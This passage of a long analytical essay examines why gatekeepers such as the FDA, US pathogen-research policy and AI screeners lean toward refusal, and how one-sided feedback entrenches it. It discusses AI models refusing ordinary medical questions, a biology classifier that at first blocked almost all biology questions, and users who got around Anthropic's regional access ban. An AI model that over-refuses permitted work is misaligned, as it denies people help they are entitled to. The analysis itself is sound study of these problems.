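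Suppose a reviewer counts the full loss from a false approval but only a twentieth of the loss from a false rejection. With the losses used earlier, *B* in the threshold formula falls from 20 lives to 1, and the threshold falls from 0.1% to 0.0050%. This reviewer would refuse even a typical proposal that the screener had passed, because its 0.0053% chance of being dangerous is above the threshold.

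The victims of a false approval aren't always easy to identify. A patient who dies while taking a useless cancer drug looks much like a patient who dies because no drug exists. The heart attacks that Vioxx caused looked like any others. An epidemic that began in a laboratory might also be hard to trace to its source. But suspicion can be enough to attract blame. Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) reports that concern about the origins of Covid-19 led to calls for more oversight of American laboratories, although the lapses were alleged to have happened thousands of miles away.

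### Thalidomide and Frances Kelsey

Few false approvals have had victims as visible as thalidomide's. Doctors in West Germany, Britain and many other countries gave the sedative to pregnant women, and more than 10,000 children were born with severe defects, often missing or shortened limbs.

The American company Merrell applied to sell thalidomide in September 1960. The FDA gave the file to Frances Kelsey, who had joined the agency a month before. The drug could go on sale unless the FDA objected within 60 days. Kelsey thought the safety evidence was thin and told Merrell that its application was incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. She did this repeatedly for more than a year, while Merrell complained to her superiors. In 1961 she read a report of nerve damage in British patients, and later asked for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy. Doctors abroad linked the drug to birth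 defects that November, and Merrell withdrew its application in March 1962.

The *Washington Post* made Kelsey famous in July, President Kennedy gave her a medal in August, and Congress tightened the drug law in October. Before reports of thalidomide's harm arrived from abroad, she had been known as the official holding up a popular sedative. If no other country had approved the drug, she might have kept that reputation.

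Kelsey's medal is poor evidence that refusing drugs helps a reviewer's career, because most correct refusals get no such recognition. FDA reviewers probably learned more from imagining what would have happened to her if she had approved the drug.

### Complaints from inside the agency

Alexander Schmidt, then head of the FDA, said in 1974 that he could not find any case of a congressional committee investigating the agency's failure to approve a new drug. He said hearings criticising its approvals had been too frequent to count. He was exaggerating slightly, since senators had heard Peltzman and Wardell complain about unavailable drugs a year earlier. But those hearings were about the law in general, and no reviewer had to defend a particular refusal.

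Henry Miller, a physician who worked at the FDA from 1979 to 1994, described the same pressure in *To America's Health* (2000). In the early 1980s he led the team that reviewed human insulin made by genetically modified bacteria, the first drug of its kind. The team was ready to recommend approval after four months, at a time when the average review took about two and a half years. By Miller's account, his supervisor agreed that the drug was safe and effective but would not sign, because a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong. Miller got a more senior official to sign while the supervisor was on holiday.

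Miller's story is direct evidence of a reviewer delaying a good drug out of fear of blame. It is also a single case, told by someone who became a prominent critic of the FDA, and the agency approved the drug in five months. Schmidt's and Miller's accounts are good evidence of what officials worried about, but they don't show how many good drugs that worry kept off the market.

### When patients can see the delay

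In his history of the FDA, *Reputation and Power* (2010), Daniel Carpenter argues instead that officials protect the agency's reputation with several audiences, including Congress, doctors, scientists, drug companies and patients. Approval is hard to take back without admitting a mistake, which gives the agency a reason to wait. But waiting can also damage its reputation if the people who want the drug are organised and the press covers their case. On this account, the lean toward refusal should shrink or even reverse for some diseases.

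Carpenter tested this in a 2002 paper on 450 drugs that the FDA reviewed between 1977 and 2000. The agency approved drugs faster when the disease had a wealthy patients' organisation and when newspapers and television covered it more. This may be partly because patients' groups and reporters focus on diseases for which a good treatment is expected soon. Still, the pattern is hard to explain if the agency fears only false approvals.

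HIV is the best-known example. In October 1988 activists from the group ACT UP surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs. The protesters were themselves victims of the delay, which made its harm visible. The FDA approved the drug ddI in 1991 largely because it improved patients' immune cell counts, before anyone had shown that it helped them live longer. The next year it made this practice a general rule, called accelerated approval. A company can sell a drug for a serious disease based on a substitute measure, such as a shrinking tumour, if that measure is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit and the company then runs a trial to confirm it.

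Protest does not explain every quick approval. The FDA approved the first HIV drug, AZT, in March 1987, less than four months after the application and well before the demonstration. In the main trial, 19 patients on the placebo had died, compared with one on AZT. Evidence that strong would probably have persuaded even a cautious reviewer.

Cancer drugs fit the asymmetry argument less well, because the FDA has approved many that later failed to show a benefit. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff reported in *JAMA* in 2024 on 46 uses of cancer drugs that had received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, follow-up trials had shown that 20 of them (43%) lengthened or improved patients' lives. The FDA had given full approval to 29, so at least nine received it without showing either benefit. The agency went further with the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab in 2021. It granted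 accelerated approval even though none of its outside advisers had voted that the evidence showed the drug worked. The maker abandoned the drug in 2024.

A drug that hasn't shown a benefit may still have one, and for a fatal cancer a high rate of failure can be worth accepting. But an agency that leaned uniformly toward refusal would not have this approval record. Its standards also would not be too lax for some diseases, as Montazerhodjat and Lo calculated they are for prostate cancer and diabetes.

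The pressure to refuse seems well established, since people who felt it have described it and the incentives are easy to understand. Its effect on decisions depends on who scrutinizes them. It should be strongest where the people who would benefit from approval don't know who they are. This is true of much pathogen research, since people can't form a patients' group for an epidemic that hasn't started. Scientists and funders offset some of this pressure. Scientists know exactly what the gatekeeper refused and can complain loudly, and funders want the research they pay for to go ahead.

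### The US policy on dangerous pathogen research

The United States Government's *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated July 20, gives a current example of the incentives that a gatekeeper can create. It bans federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which it defines by two conditions. The first is that the work seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes:

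1. making a biological agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" organisms built from mirror-image molecules
2. weakening people's immunity to it or the effect of a vaccine
3. making it resist treatment or escape detection
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
5. changing which hosts or tissues it can infect
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
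7. creating or recreating an agent that is extinct or eradicated.

The second condition is that the work "could result in significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system or large trade losses in farming. Without this condition, the ban would cover much ordinary microbiology, because the list of agents includes any microbe that can harm a living thing.

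A second category, "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, covers work that could have one of the seven outcomes and the same kind of consequences. The government can fund this work only after a new independent review body recommends it. Elsewhere, the policy defines research as having "the potential" for an outcome if experts would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood", even if they are far from certain. Outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely do not count.

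The policy doesn't put a number on "non-trivial", so one reviewer could take it to mean 1% and another 10%. The term also applies only to the chance of a change in the microbe, such as new drug resistance, and not to the chance that the change will harm anyone. The policy's test for harm is only that it "could" happen.

An official advisory board proposed a much narrower test in 2016, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. It would have required extra review for research "reasonably anticipated" to produce a pathogen that was both highly virulent and likely to spread widely and uncontrollably among people. The bird flu project could well meet both criteria. Most work on drug resistance in slow-spreading bacteria would probably not meet the second. Under the 2026 policy, however, a single outcome from the list is enough to raise the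 question.

The ban also stops reviewers from approving the bird flu project on condition that it moves to a more secure laboratory. An applicant's risk plan must ensure that no dangerous gain-of-function research takes place, so an experiment designed to make the virus spread would be barred even with better containment.

For that experiment, the ban may well be right. *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by GAO, the investigators who work for Congress, found broad consensus that altering possible pandemic pathogens poses safety and security risks, but no broad agreement on how far the research had led directly to vaccines or treatments. If *H* is huge and *B* is uncertain and possibly small, refusing the whole category avoids arguing over each case. But the seven outcomes cover far more than pathogens that could cause a pandemic.

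### What the policy rewards and punishes

The lead scientist on each project must declare in writing whether it is dangerous or potentially dangerous, and the university must certify the declaration. If the scientist thinks the work might qualify, a university committee helps write a risk-benefit analysis, and later a full assessment and a safety plan. The independent body aims to make its recommendation within 90 days of receiving the documents, but can do so within 30 days in an emergency or when the work is critical to national security.

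A scientist who declares the work harmless avoids all this but takes a risk. The funding agency checks the declarations for proposals it is considering, and the review body may audit up to 25% of the "not dangerous" ones each year. After a violation, the scientist and the university can lose their current federal funding and be barred from new life sciences funding for up to five years. These penalties can also apply to an honest scientist who fails to recognise that a project has unexpectedly become dangerous. The policy also ties compliance to the False Claims Act, which lets the government sue people who obtain its money by deceit.

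A rough calculation shows how these rules could affect a scientist with a borderline project. Suppose declaring the project potentially dangerous delays it by 90 days, or about 0.25 years, and an auditor who disagreed with a "not dangerous" declaration would impose the full five-year penalty. With a 25% chance of an audit, the scientist can expect to lose less time by flagging the project if the chance of disagreement is above 0.25/(0.25 × 5), or 20%. If an audit is certain, the threshold drops to 5%. A university that could lose funding for all its laboratories would want its scientists to flag projects at a much lower chance than that.

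Penalising missed dangers more than false alarms makes sense at this stage because applicants want their grants, believe in their work and dislike paperwork, so without a penalty they would probably flag too little. This reasoning doesn't apply to the university committee, the funding agency or the review body, whose members do not need the project to go ahead and could face questions if it went wrong.

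The policy has no provision for auditing or penalising wrong flags. The review body can correct a wrong flag by finding that the project is not dangerous, but by then the project has lost at least the time the review took, while the people who raised the flag lose nothing. The 90-day target applies only "to the extent practicable", and the body faces no consequence for missing it, unlike the FDA under its user fee deadlines.

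Two provisions could expose overcaution indirectly. The review body must publish an annual report on its recommendations, and the White House science office may check a sample of studies for consistency between agencies. If the report included the number of flagged projects that the body cleared, outsiders could see whether universities were flagging too many. The policy does not require that figure, and GAO found that the health department tends to withhold information about its risk reviews from the public.

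Scientists disagree about how the new U.S. rules on pathogen research will turn out. In *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, Reardon (2026) reports that Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter control of such experiments, said the policy could end up anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall thought its purpose was to chill infectious disease research of all kinds. The microbiologists' society ASM (2026) objected that the definitions are broad, the penalties high and the line between "dangerous" and "potentially dangerous" unclear. That combination gives scientists a reason to avoid whole subjects, since they can't be sure which work would be penalized.

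Jay Bhattacharya, director of the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, defends the policy as a way to hold people responsible. In an article quoted in Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), he argued that some research is too risky to pursue, that everyone in biomedical research must watch for risks, and that scientists, institutions and funders will be accountable for reporting them. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (Bhattacharya, 2026), he also asked scientists to weigh the benefits and risks of every experiment. The penalties give them a strong reason to think about the risks, but nothing comparable rewards them for judging the benefits correctly.

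### The tuberculosis suspensions

Scientists had already seen a broad definition put into practice. An executive order of May 5, 2025 listed nearly the same seven outcomes and required agencies to suspend such research until a new policy was ready. NIH's *Terminating or Suspending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research* (2025), a notice dated June 18, required all grant holders to review their own work and report anything that met the definition by June 30, and NIH would not accept requests for exceptions.

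By July NIH had suspended more than 40 awards. Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns on HIV, tuberculosis and hepatitis C, counted at least 22 on tuberculosis. NIH had another 172 awards on a list for possible suspension.

The reasons for the order were serious. *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate*, in The New Atlantis, recounts critics' long-standing warning that an experiment meant to prepare for a pandemic could start one. Lipsitch gave the order cautious support, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. A pause is easier to reverse than a pathogen's escape, and a government that doubted its own past reviews had some reason to stop the projects first and sort them afterwards. Twelve of the tuberculosis awards were listed under drug resistance, and a laboratory strain that no drug could treat would be hazardous.

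Treatment Action Group replied that most of the suspended studies used common methods to find out how the tuberculosis bacterium already resists antibiotics or hides from the immune system. Some aimed to weaken the bacterium, and all had passed peer review and met existing safety rules. The group also cited a *Washington Post* report that NIH's deputy director, Matthew Memoli, had overruled the agency's experts and added to the list nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that the experts considered safe.

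Research on the scientific literature gives the objectors some support. In *Discerning dangerous gain of function*, Godbold, Sharkey and colleagues (2026) examined about 20,100 papers that mention "gain of function" and narrowed them to 145 that appeared dangerous. *Most gain of function research is not dangerous* (2026), a summary by a past collaborator of some of the researchers, reports that 86 of these described experiments, of which only 15 met the government's criteria. Most of the 86 were about drug resistance in bacteria and fungi and stayed within the original organism. By this count, a gatekeeper that stopped all 86 would have been wrong about 71. But the count depends on how strictly one reads the criteria, which is what the two sides disagree about.

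Tuberculosis kills about 1.3 million people a year, so even a small chance of progress is valuable. Suppose the 22 suspended projects together had a 1% chance of leading to something that would cut those deaths by 1%, or 13,000 a year. By the delay formula, a 16-month pause would then lead to about 170 expected deaths. To prevent as many deaths, the pause would have to remove about a one-in-six chance of an escape that killed 1,000 people. That chance seems far too high for laboratory work on a disease that spreads slowly and is already common.

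Suspending most of the tuberculosis awards looks overcautious on the public evidence, but much of that evidence comes from opponents of the suspensions, and NIH has not published its reasons for each award. The episode only partly fits the asymmetry argument. If the *Post* is right, the specialists who might have feared for their careers called the studies safe, and the lean toward refusal came from a senior official carrying out a president's order.

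The suspensions outlasted the order's original purpose. When the new policy came out, NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) said that flagged work would stay paused until NIH issued detailed guidance and the review body existed. Agencies had 90 days to set up the body and 120 days to write the guidance, although another passage of the policy allows 180. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* gave mid-November as the planned start. In early September, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still listed the flagged research as paused.

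There seems to be no public record yet of how the review body has judged any project since November, so nobody can say whether it leans toward refusal. Even on the planned timetable, the suspended awards would have to wait longer. Universities have until January 2027 to set up their committees, and no potentially dangerous proposal can go forward until its university has procedures in place. A 90-day review that began in mid-November would end in February, 19 months after the suspensions.

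### How software could inherit the lean

People choose an AI screener's training examples, instructions and threshold, and each of these choices can build their caution into the software, even though the screener itself has no career to protect and cannot be called before Congress.

An AI screener can pick up gatekeepers' lean toward refusal most directly from its training labels. If an operator trains it on past decisions, it learns to predict what reviewers refused rather than what was dangerous. A model trained on NIH's final list from 2025 might learn that research on drug-resistant tuberculosis is dangerous, including the studies that NIH's own experts had cleared. It couldn't tell a judgement about biology from a decision made for political reasons.

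The rule for combining reviewers' labels can also make a screener more cautious. Godbold and colleagues had three biodefence specialists, each with more than 15 years of experience, judge 22 papers on viruses. They agreed that nine were dangerous gain-of-function research and that six were not, and split on the other seven. An operator that labelled a paper dangerous only when all three specialists judged it so would label nine dangerous, while an operator that needed only one of them would label 16. A screener trained on the second set of labels would learn a much broader idea of danger from the same experts. Operators could limit this by asking reviewers separately how likely a project is to be dangerous and whether they would refuse it, and training only on the first answer.

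Training penalties are a second route. Dangerous examples are rare, so developers often make a missed danger count for more than a false alarm, to stop the model from simply calling everything safe. If a missed danger counts *w* times as much, a well-trained model will report a score of

*wp* / (*wp* + 1 − *p*)

for a project whose true chance of danger is *p*. With *w* at 100, a project with a 0.005% chance gets a score of about 0.5%. An operator that compared this score with its 0.1% threshold would refuse the project, although the true chance is only a twentieth of the threshold. The caution has entered twice, once in training and once in the threshold. The operator can correct for this by converting the scores back, or by raising the cut-off to about 9%, which is what a true chance of 0.1% looks like on the inflated scale. It can do neither if the company that built the model never disclosed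 the weighting.

Human ratings can also teach chat models to refuse too often. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic wrote in *Constitutional AI* (2022) that an earlier model had often refused to engage with controversial questions because raters had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests. Raters looking at a harmful request had less reason to think about the legitimate users who would later get the same evasive answer. This may help explain why some current models refuse ordinary medical questions, though nobody outside the companies that build them can confirm it.

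Vague rules make both problems worse. A screener told to flag anything that "could potentially" alter a microbe's host range can flag most experiments in virology and still be following its instructions. People usually soften such a rule with unwritten knowledge of what is normal in their field. Software may lack that knowledge, or may fill the gap by interpreting "non-trivial" differently each time it runs. In *Ethical criteria for self-identifying societal risk associated with dangerous gain-of-function research*, Delarosa, Sharkey and Hollo (2025) draw on their experience of earlier federal review boards to suggest a layered process for judging how serious a project's consequences for society might be. An operator could turn criteria like these into written questions for the screener and set a numerical threshold for a non-trivial likelihood.

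The operator's own fear of blame may be the hardest cause of overcaution to remove. If a project that the AI system had approved caused an epidemic, it would be a disaster for the operator, whereas refusals would lead to complaints. Companies that sell chatbots have some reason to limit refusals because their customers can switch to a competitor, but scientists who need a government's approval usually can't go elsewhere. An operator could therefore keep lowering the threshold for refusal after every scare and never hear a strong argument for raising it. It could also blame the software for unpopular refusals, whereas a human committee has to defend its own decisions.

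Human review of the flags does not necessarily help. A reviewer who clears a flagged project goes on record as having ignored a warning, and investigators will find that record first if the project later causes harm, while a reviewer who upholds the flag can use the screener's judgement as an excuse. At realistic base rates most flags are wrong, so reviewers would have to overrule the screener nearly every time to be right, taking some personal risk each time. An operator that wants honest reviews should require written reasons for upholding a flag as well as for clearing one, and could have reviewers judge each proposal before they see the screener's recommendation.

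## Learning when refused projects leave no result

Even if its reviewers are honest and careful, an operator will rarely find out which of its refusals were mistakes, because nobody does the refused experiments and there are no results to check. It can usually see whether a project it approved caused harm. This one-sided feedback becomes a problem when the operator retrains its screener on its own record, because no new results will correct the mistaken refusals.

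### Three rounds of retraining

Suppose an operator handles 1,100 types of routine experiment, with 20 projects of each type a year. The worst outcome is a laboratory incident that staff can clean up. In 1,000 of the types, 5% of projects lead to an incident, and in the other 100, 20% do, but the operator doesn't know which types are which. Its threshold for refusal is a 10% chance of an incident, so it should approve the 1,000 safer types and refuse the other 100.

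In the first year it approves everything. After each year, it retrains the screener to refuse any type where more than 10% of projects so far have led to an incident. Some of the safer types have an unlucky first year, with three or more incidents in 20 projects, and some of the riskier types have a lucky one.

| Rounds of retraining | Safer types wrongly refused (of 1,000) | Riskier types wrongly approved (of 100) |
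|---|---|---|
| **One** | 75 | 21 |
| **Two** | 97 | 6 |
| **Three** | 105 | 2 |

The riskier types of project that the screener approved keep causing incidents until it recognizes the risk. The safer types that it refused produce no more results, so one unlucky year counts against them permanently.

The operator would not see the problem in anything it measures. The incident rate among approved projects falls from 6.4% in the first year to 5.1% in the third, which looks like progress. Every refused project type has a recorded incident rate above 10%, so the refusals seem to have been proven right.

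Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano (2020) proved in *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story* that a model can keep making this mistake however many new cases arrive. In their example, a tenth of the cases are of a kind that the other cases reveal nothing about, and these deserve approval by a narrow margin. The first version of the model has a fixed chance of refusing them. If it does, and the model learns only from cases it approves, it may never receive another result of that kind, and the losses grow for as long as it runs.

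### Selective labels, apple tasting and reject inference

Researchers in different fields have studied this problem under different names. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named it in 2017 in *The Selective Labels Problem*, using bail decisions as an example. A court learns whether a defendant would miss a hearing only if the judge releases that defendant. Researchers who compare an algorithm's decisions with the judges' therefore have no outcomes for the people the judges jailed. Medicine has a similar problem, called verification bias, because doctors give the definitive test for a disease mainly to patients they already suspect of having it. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces work on verification bias back to 1983.

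A common correction gives extra weight to approved cases that resemble the refused ones. It works only if approval was unrelated to the outcome among cases with the same recorded facts, and if every kind of case had some chance of approval. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) relies on both assumptions for its exact estimates. A research gatekeeper would often violate them. Reviewers may act on information that isn't in the file, such as a laboratory's reputation. And if they always refuse a certain kind of project, there are no approved examples to weight.

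*Apple Tasting Revisited* (Grant and Leslie, 2021) explains that the name "apple tasting" comes from a problem set in a packing plant. A worker judges apples by their appearance and can check one by tasting it, but the plant can't sell a tasted apple. The worker learns only from the apples tasted, much as a gatekeeper learns only from the projects it approves.

One early solution was to reverse some refusals at random, less often as time went on. Grant and Leslie study another, called Thompson sampling. The system picks at random among the explanations that are still plausible, choosing likelier ones more often, and acts as if its pick were true. It would sometimes approve a type of project that seemed too risky after only a few results, but hardly ever one with a long record of incidents. Grant and Leslie prove that the total extra loss, compared with knowing the truth from the start, grows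 no faster than roughly the square root of the number of decisions. The limit on the average extra loss per decision therefore falls by about half when there are four times as many decisions.

This guarantee assumes that results arrive immediately and that each mistake causes a limited loss, which later good decisions can make up for. Under similar conditions, Wei (2021), in *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels*, found that the best policy starts lenient and becomes stricter as results come in, at least when the decision-maker ignores differences between applicants. Jiang and colleagues also cite a study of spam filters in which random reversals did worse than simply retraining on the available results.

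Lenders use "reject inference" to guess how refused applicants would have repaid. The simplest method counts them all as defaulters, which builds the lender's past caution into the next model. Another reweights the accepted loans to represent all applicants. *Deep Generative Models for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) says this method assumes that the chance of default doesn't depend on whether the lender accepted the loan. A third method assumes that refused applicants were riskier than similar accepted ones, by a margin the lender chooses.

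Lenders can rarely check these guesses, but *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) used data from a company that had approved 1,967 small loans in Spain at random. Of these, 66% went bad, compared with 39% of the loans it had approved in the normal way. The lender's refusals had evidently kept out many bad risks, and a model trained only on accepted customers could easily underestimate the risk of lending to everyone else. In a simulation, tests on accepted loans suggested that about 1.4% of a model's approvals would go bad, when the true figure was about 21%.

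With one-sided feedback, an operator that judges each type of project by its own record will tend to keep refusing types that were merely unlucky, while one that assumes refused projects are as safe as approved ones will probably approve too many. Kozodoi and colleagues found that reject inference improved lending models only modestly. Including refused applicants when testing a model helped more, even with rough guesses about how they would have repaid.

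### Approving some borderline projects at random

The most direct remedy is to create the missing results. In the retraining example, the operator could approve a random share of the projects it would otherwise refuse, until each refused type had 20 new results. If it did this after the first round, about 69 of the 75 wrongly refused types would pass based on the new results. So would about 16 of the 79 riskier refused types, though further incidents would soon show that most of those were risky. The whole exercise would cause about 390 incidents.

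Retesting only the borderline types would cause far fewer incidents. About 60 of the 75 wrongly refused types had exactly three incidents in the first year, one more than the limit, but only about 20 of the 79 riskier types did. Retesting the types with three incidents would cause about 140 incidents and clear 55 of the safer types. The operator would have to choose projects at random within each type, because if reviewers picked the ones that looked safest, the operator would learn little about the others.

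*Fair Classification with Partial Feedback* describes a more extreme approach, approving every case of a kind that has no past results. But approving more cases to learn from them can also mean approving many more bad ones. In *Unbiased Decisions Reduce Regret*, Gal, Singh and colleagues (2023) trained a model to correct for missing results and tested it on census data as a stand-in for loan applications. It accepted 83% of the good cases, compared with 59% for an ordinary model, but only 31% of the cases it accepted were good, compared with 78% for the ordinary model. They got better results when they used the corrected model only to choose which cases to approve as experiments.

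Random approval also reveals little about rare harms. If each project has a chance *r* of causing harm, the chance that *n* projects all end safely is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The highest rate that *n* safe results leave plausible is the one that makes this chance 5%, which is approximately

*r* = 3/*n*.

If a procedure has caused no harm in n cases, its harm rate is probably below about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who have not yet had a disaster with a procedure. Applied to research screening, 50 approvals without harm show only that the harm rate is probably below about 6%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 approvals without harm, and lowering it to one in a million takes about 3 million.

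The limit is not an estimate of the risk. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) warns that using such limits as conservative estimates can backfire in later calculations. For example, an operator with a 0.1% threshold that treated the 6% limit as the probability of danger would refuse a type of project that had just ended safely 50 times in a row. The operator should instead combine those results with whatever else it knows about the work.

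When the possible harm is a pandemic, approving projects at random to collect data could cause one. If each project had a 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic, 3,000 random approvals would start three on average. Random approval is therefore suitable only when the operator can contain and repair the worst outcome. Even then, the harm has to appear soon enough for the operator to notice it. A technician's infection may show within weeks, but a published method could help an attacker ten years later, after the operator had recorded the project as safe.

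### Comparing lenient and strict reviewers

Operators can also learn by comparing strict and lenient reviewers. Suppose an operator assigns proposals at random, 1,000 to each reviewer. A lenient reviewer approves 900, of which 27 lead to incidents, and a strict reviewer approves 700, of which 17 do. The lenient reviewer's extra 200 approvals lead to ten extra incidents, a rate of 5%. If the threshold for refusal is a 10% risk of an incident, the strict reviewer is refusing projects that should go ahead.

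Lakkaraju and colleagues used a related method to compare algorithms with judges. Here, the screener would remove the 200 projects it considered riskiest from the lenient reviewer's 900 approvals. If the remaining 700 had led to fewer than 17 incidents, the screener would have chosen better than the strict reviewer. Neither comparison provides information about the 100 projects that even the lenient reviewer refused.

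The first comparison also assumes that the strict reviewer refuses everything the lenient one would. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* shows how this can fail in an invented example where three judges decide who was negligent. The judge who found the most people liable was wrong about only 20 people, while the judge who found the fewest liable was wrong about 180. The judges differ in skill as well as strictness, so treating one as merely stricter than another gives misleading results. Two reviewers with different specialities could differ in the same way.

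Replacing human reviewers with one consistent screener would end these accidental experiments. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) makes this argument about software that screens job applicants, which can remove the bias in past human decisions only if those decisions were inconsistent enough to let through some people whom the bias would normally have kept out. An operator should therefore save its reviewers' individual verdicts before automating its decisions.

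### Refused work abroad and research from the past

Refused projects sometimes go ahead in another country. American drug regulators learned from abroad that thalidomide was dangerous and that beta blockers were useful. A research operator could keep a list of its refusals and search each year for published versions of the same work.

This method assumes that the foreign project is similar to the refused one, with comparable containment, and that outsiders would hear if it went wrong. Teams that take refused work elsewhere may also have more money or skill than those that give up. A single safe result is weak evidence, because a project with a 1% chance of disaster ends safely 99 times in 100.

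Another option is to give the screener old proposals, with the results removed, and compare its verdicts with what happened. For example, in 1974 leading biologists called for a pause in some gene-splicing experiments. The research later resumed under safety rules, and the technique made it possible to produce human insulin in bacteria. A screener that would permanently refuse all such work is probably too cautious.

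But a language model's training data almost certainly covers the insulin project, so the model might recognise it instead of judging it. The operator could avoid this by using projects that finished after the training data ends. Old research is also a one-sided sample, since most of it went ahead because somebody approved it. It contains very few disasters, so it is much better for finding false rejections than false approvals.

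### Substitutes for results when the harm could be catastrophic

For projects that could start an epidemic, the operator needs some other evidence of whether its decisions are right, and expert judgment is one option. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) proposes using consistent expert decisions in place of some of the missing results. If experts nearly always refuse a certain kind of case, the system can learn from their refusals for that kind and from real outcomes for the rest. In simulations reported in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), combining the two sources beat the alternatives except in the method's known failure mode.

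Experts can agree and still be wrong, though, especially if they trained in the same field or all fear blame for an approval. They also tend to disagree about the cases where the operator most needs help. For example, the three biodefence specialists who judged papers on viruses disagreed on seven of the 22.

Near misses, such as a worker's infection or a failed air filter, are much more common than epidemics. But Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated that one laboratory infection had a 5% to 60% chance of spreading around the world, so even a perfect count of infections would have left their estimate of pandemic risk uncertain by a factor of 12.

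Near misses are also easy to misread. After an accident, investigators can usually find earlier incidents that look like warnings, but laboratories that never had an accident may have had just as many. Counts of near misses depend on staff reporting their own mistakes, so a laboratory with few reports may be careless rather than safe. These counts are also not evidence of how people might misuse published results.

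The operator can also write test cases, such as a sound proposal and a dangerous one about the same virus, and check whether the screener tells them apart. But the "correct" answers are the opinions of whoever wrote the cases, so a high score shows only that the screener's answers match those opinions, which could be wrong about the danger.

These substitutes can still correct obvious overcaution. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked. Starting strictly and loosening later makes sense when a false approval could be catastrophic and a blocked user still gets an answer from a weaker model. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from experts, retrained it, and checked that it still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests. In the company's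 tests, the new version diverted about 85% fewer biology requests to the weaker model.

Anthropic could do this without knowing the outcomes because most people can see that a question about a blood test is harmless. It kept blocking virology, toxicology and molecular design, where harmless requests are much harder to tell from dangerous ones.

### The accounts that Anthropic blocked

Even a long investigation may not show whether a refusal was right. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) described five cases of biological research by users whose accounts Anthropic had banned. In one, the company's classifier had blocked a grant application for gain-of-function research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes severe pain and fever. The research concerned how the virus spreads and evades immunity. In another, a researcher had spent weeks planning experiments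 on how bird flu adapts to mammals, much like the bird flu project in the earlier examples.

The users had got around Anthropic's ban on access from their regions, and the chikungunya research was to take place at a military institute. But Anthropic called the people involved working scientists and wrote, "We do not assert that they intended harm." The same research could contribute to a vaccine or a weapon. In *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz quotes Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, as saying that the company did not know whether the chikungunya work was meant for weapons. Andrew Weber, a former US defence official who had reviewed the report, told Volz that the findings were examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers using AI, but the evidence Anthropic published does not establish that.

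Anthropic had good reason to ban the accounts whatever the research was for, because the users had broken its access rules. Outsiders can't investigate the separate question of whether the research itself was too dangerous, because Anthropic withheld the names of the scientists, institutions and countries, partly to protect the people involved.

The chikungunya research continued after the bans, and the platform the scientists used began sending biology questions to more permissive models from other companies. Even if the research finishes, its result may not show how dangerous it was. A new vaccine would not prove that nobody had used the same findings for a weapon, and the risk could have been large even if years passed without an attack. The scientists might not know the purpose of their own work. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, a Soviet biological weapons programme in which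 most of the thousands of researchers thought they were doing basic or defensive science.

An operator should record refusals like these as unresolved, and keep the breach of access rules separate from the estimate of danger. If the operator labelled them all dangerous and retrained its screener on those labels, the screener might learn to treat a scientist's country or employer as evidence that an experiment is dangerous. That would often be wrong. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

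## How regulators are captured: evidence from drug approval

Capture requires a group with a stake in a regulator's decisions that repeatedly bends them its way. An honest gatekeeper can be too cautious, rush before a deadline or learn the wrong lesson from its own record without being captured. The FDA looks like an obvious candidate for capture because it decides whether a rich industry may sell its products at all. Although capture is much harder to prove than to suspect, Carpenter and Moss (2014) write in *Corrosive Capture?* that a gatekeeper like the FDA seems to offer as plausible a case for it as any agency could.

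### Stigler's claim and a stricter test

The economist George Stigler gave the theory its best-known form in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), which argued that industries usually acquire regulation and run it for their own benefit. They mostly want the state to keep out new rivals, because newcomers would soon take a share of any cash subsidy. When he wrote, the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not let a new major airline start since 1938. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains.

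Stigler later advised researchers to infer a rule's real purpose from who gains by it. But almost every rule benefits somebody. If an operator allowed the bird flu experiment only in laboratories with the highest level of containment, the few laboratories that have it would lose most of their competitors, but the rule might also be a sensible way to prevent an epidemic.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, therefore ask for three things from anyone who alleges capture:

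1. an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could show to be wrong
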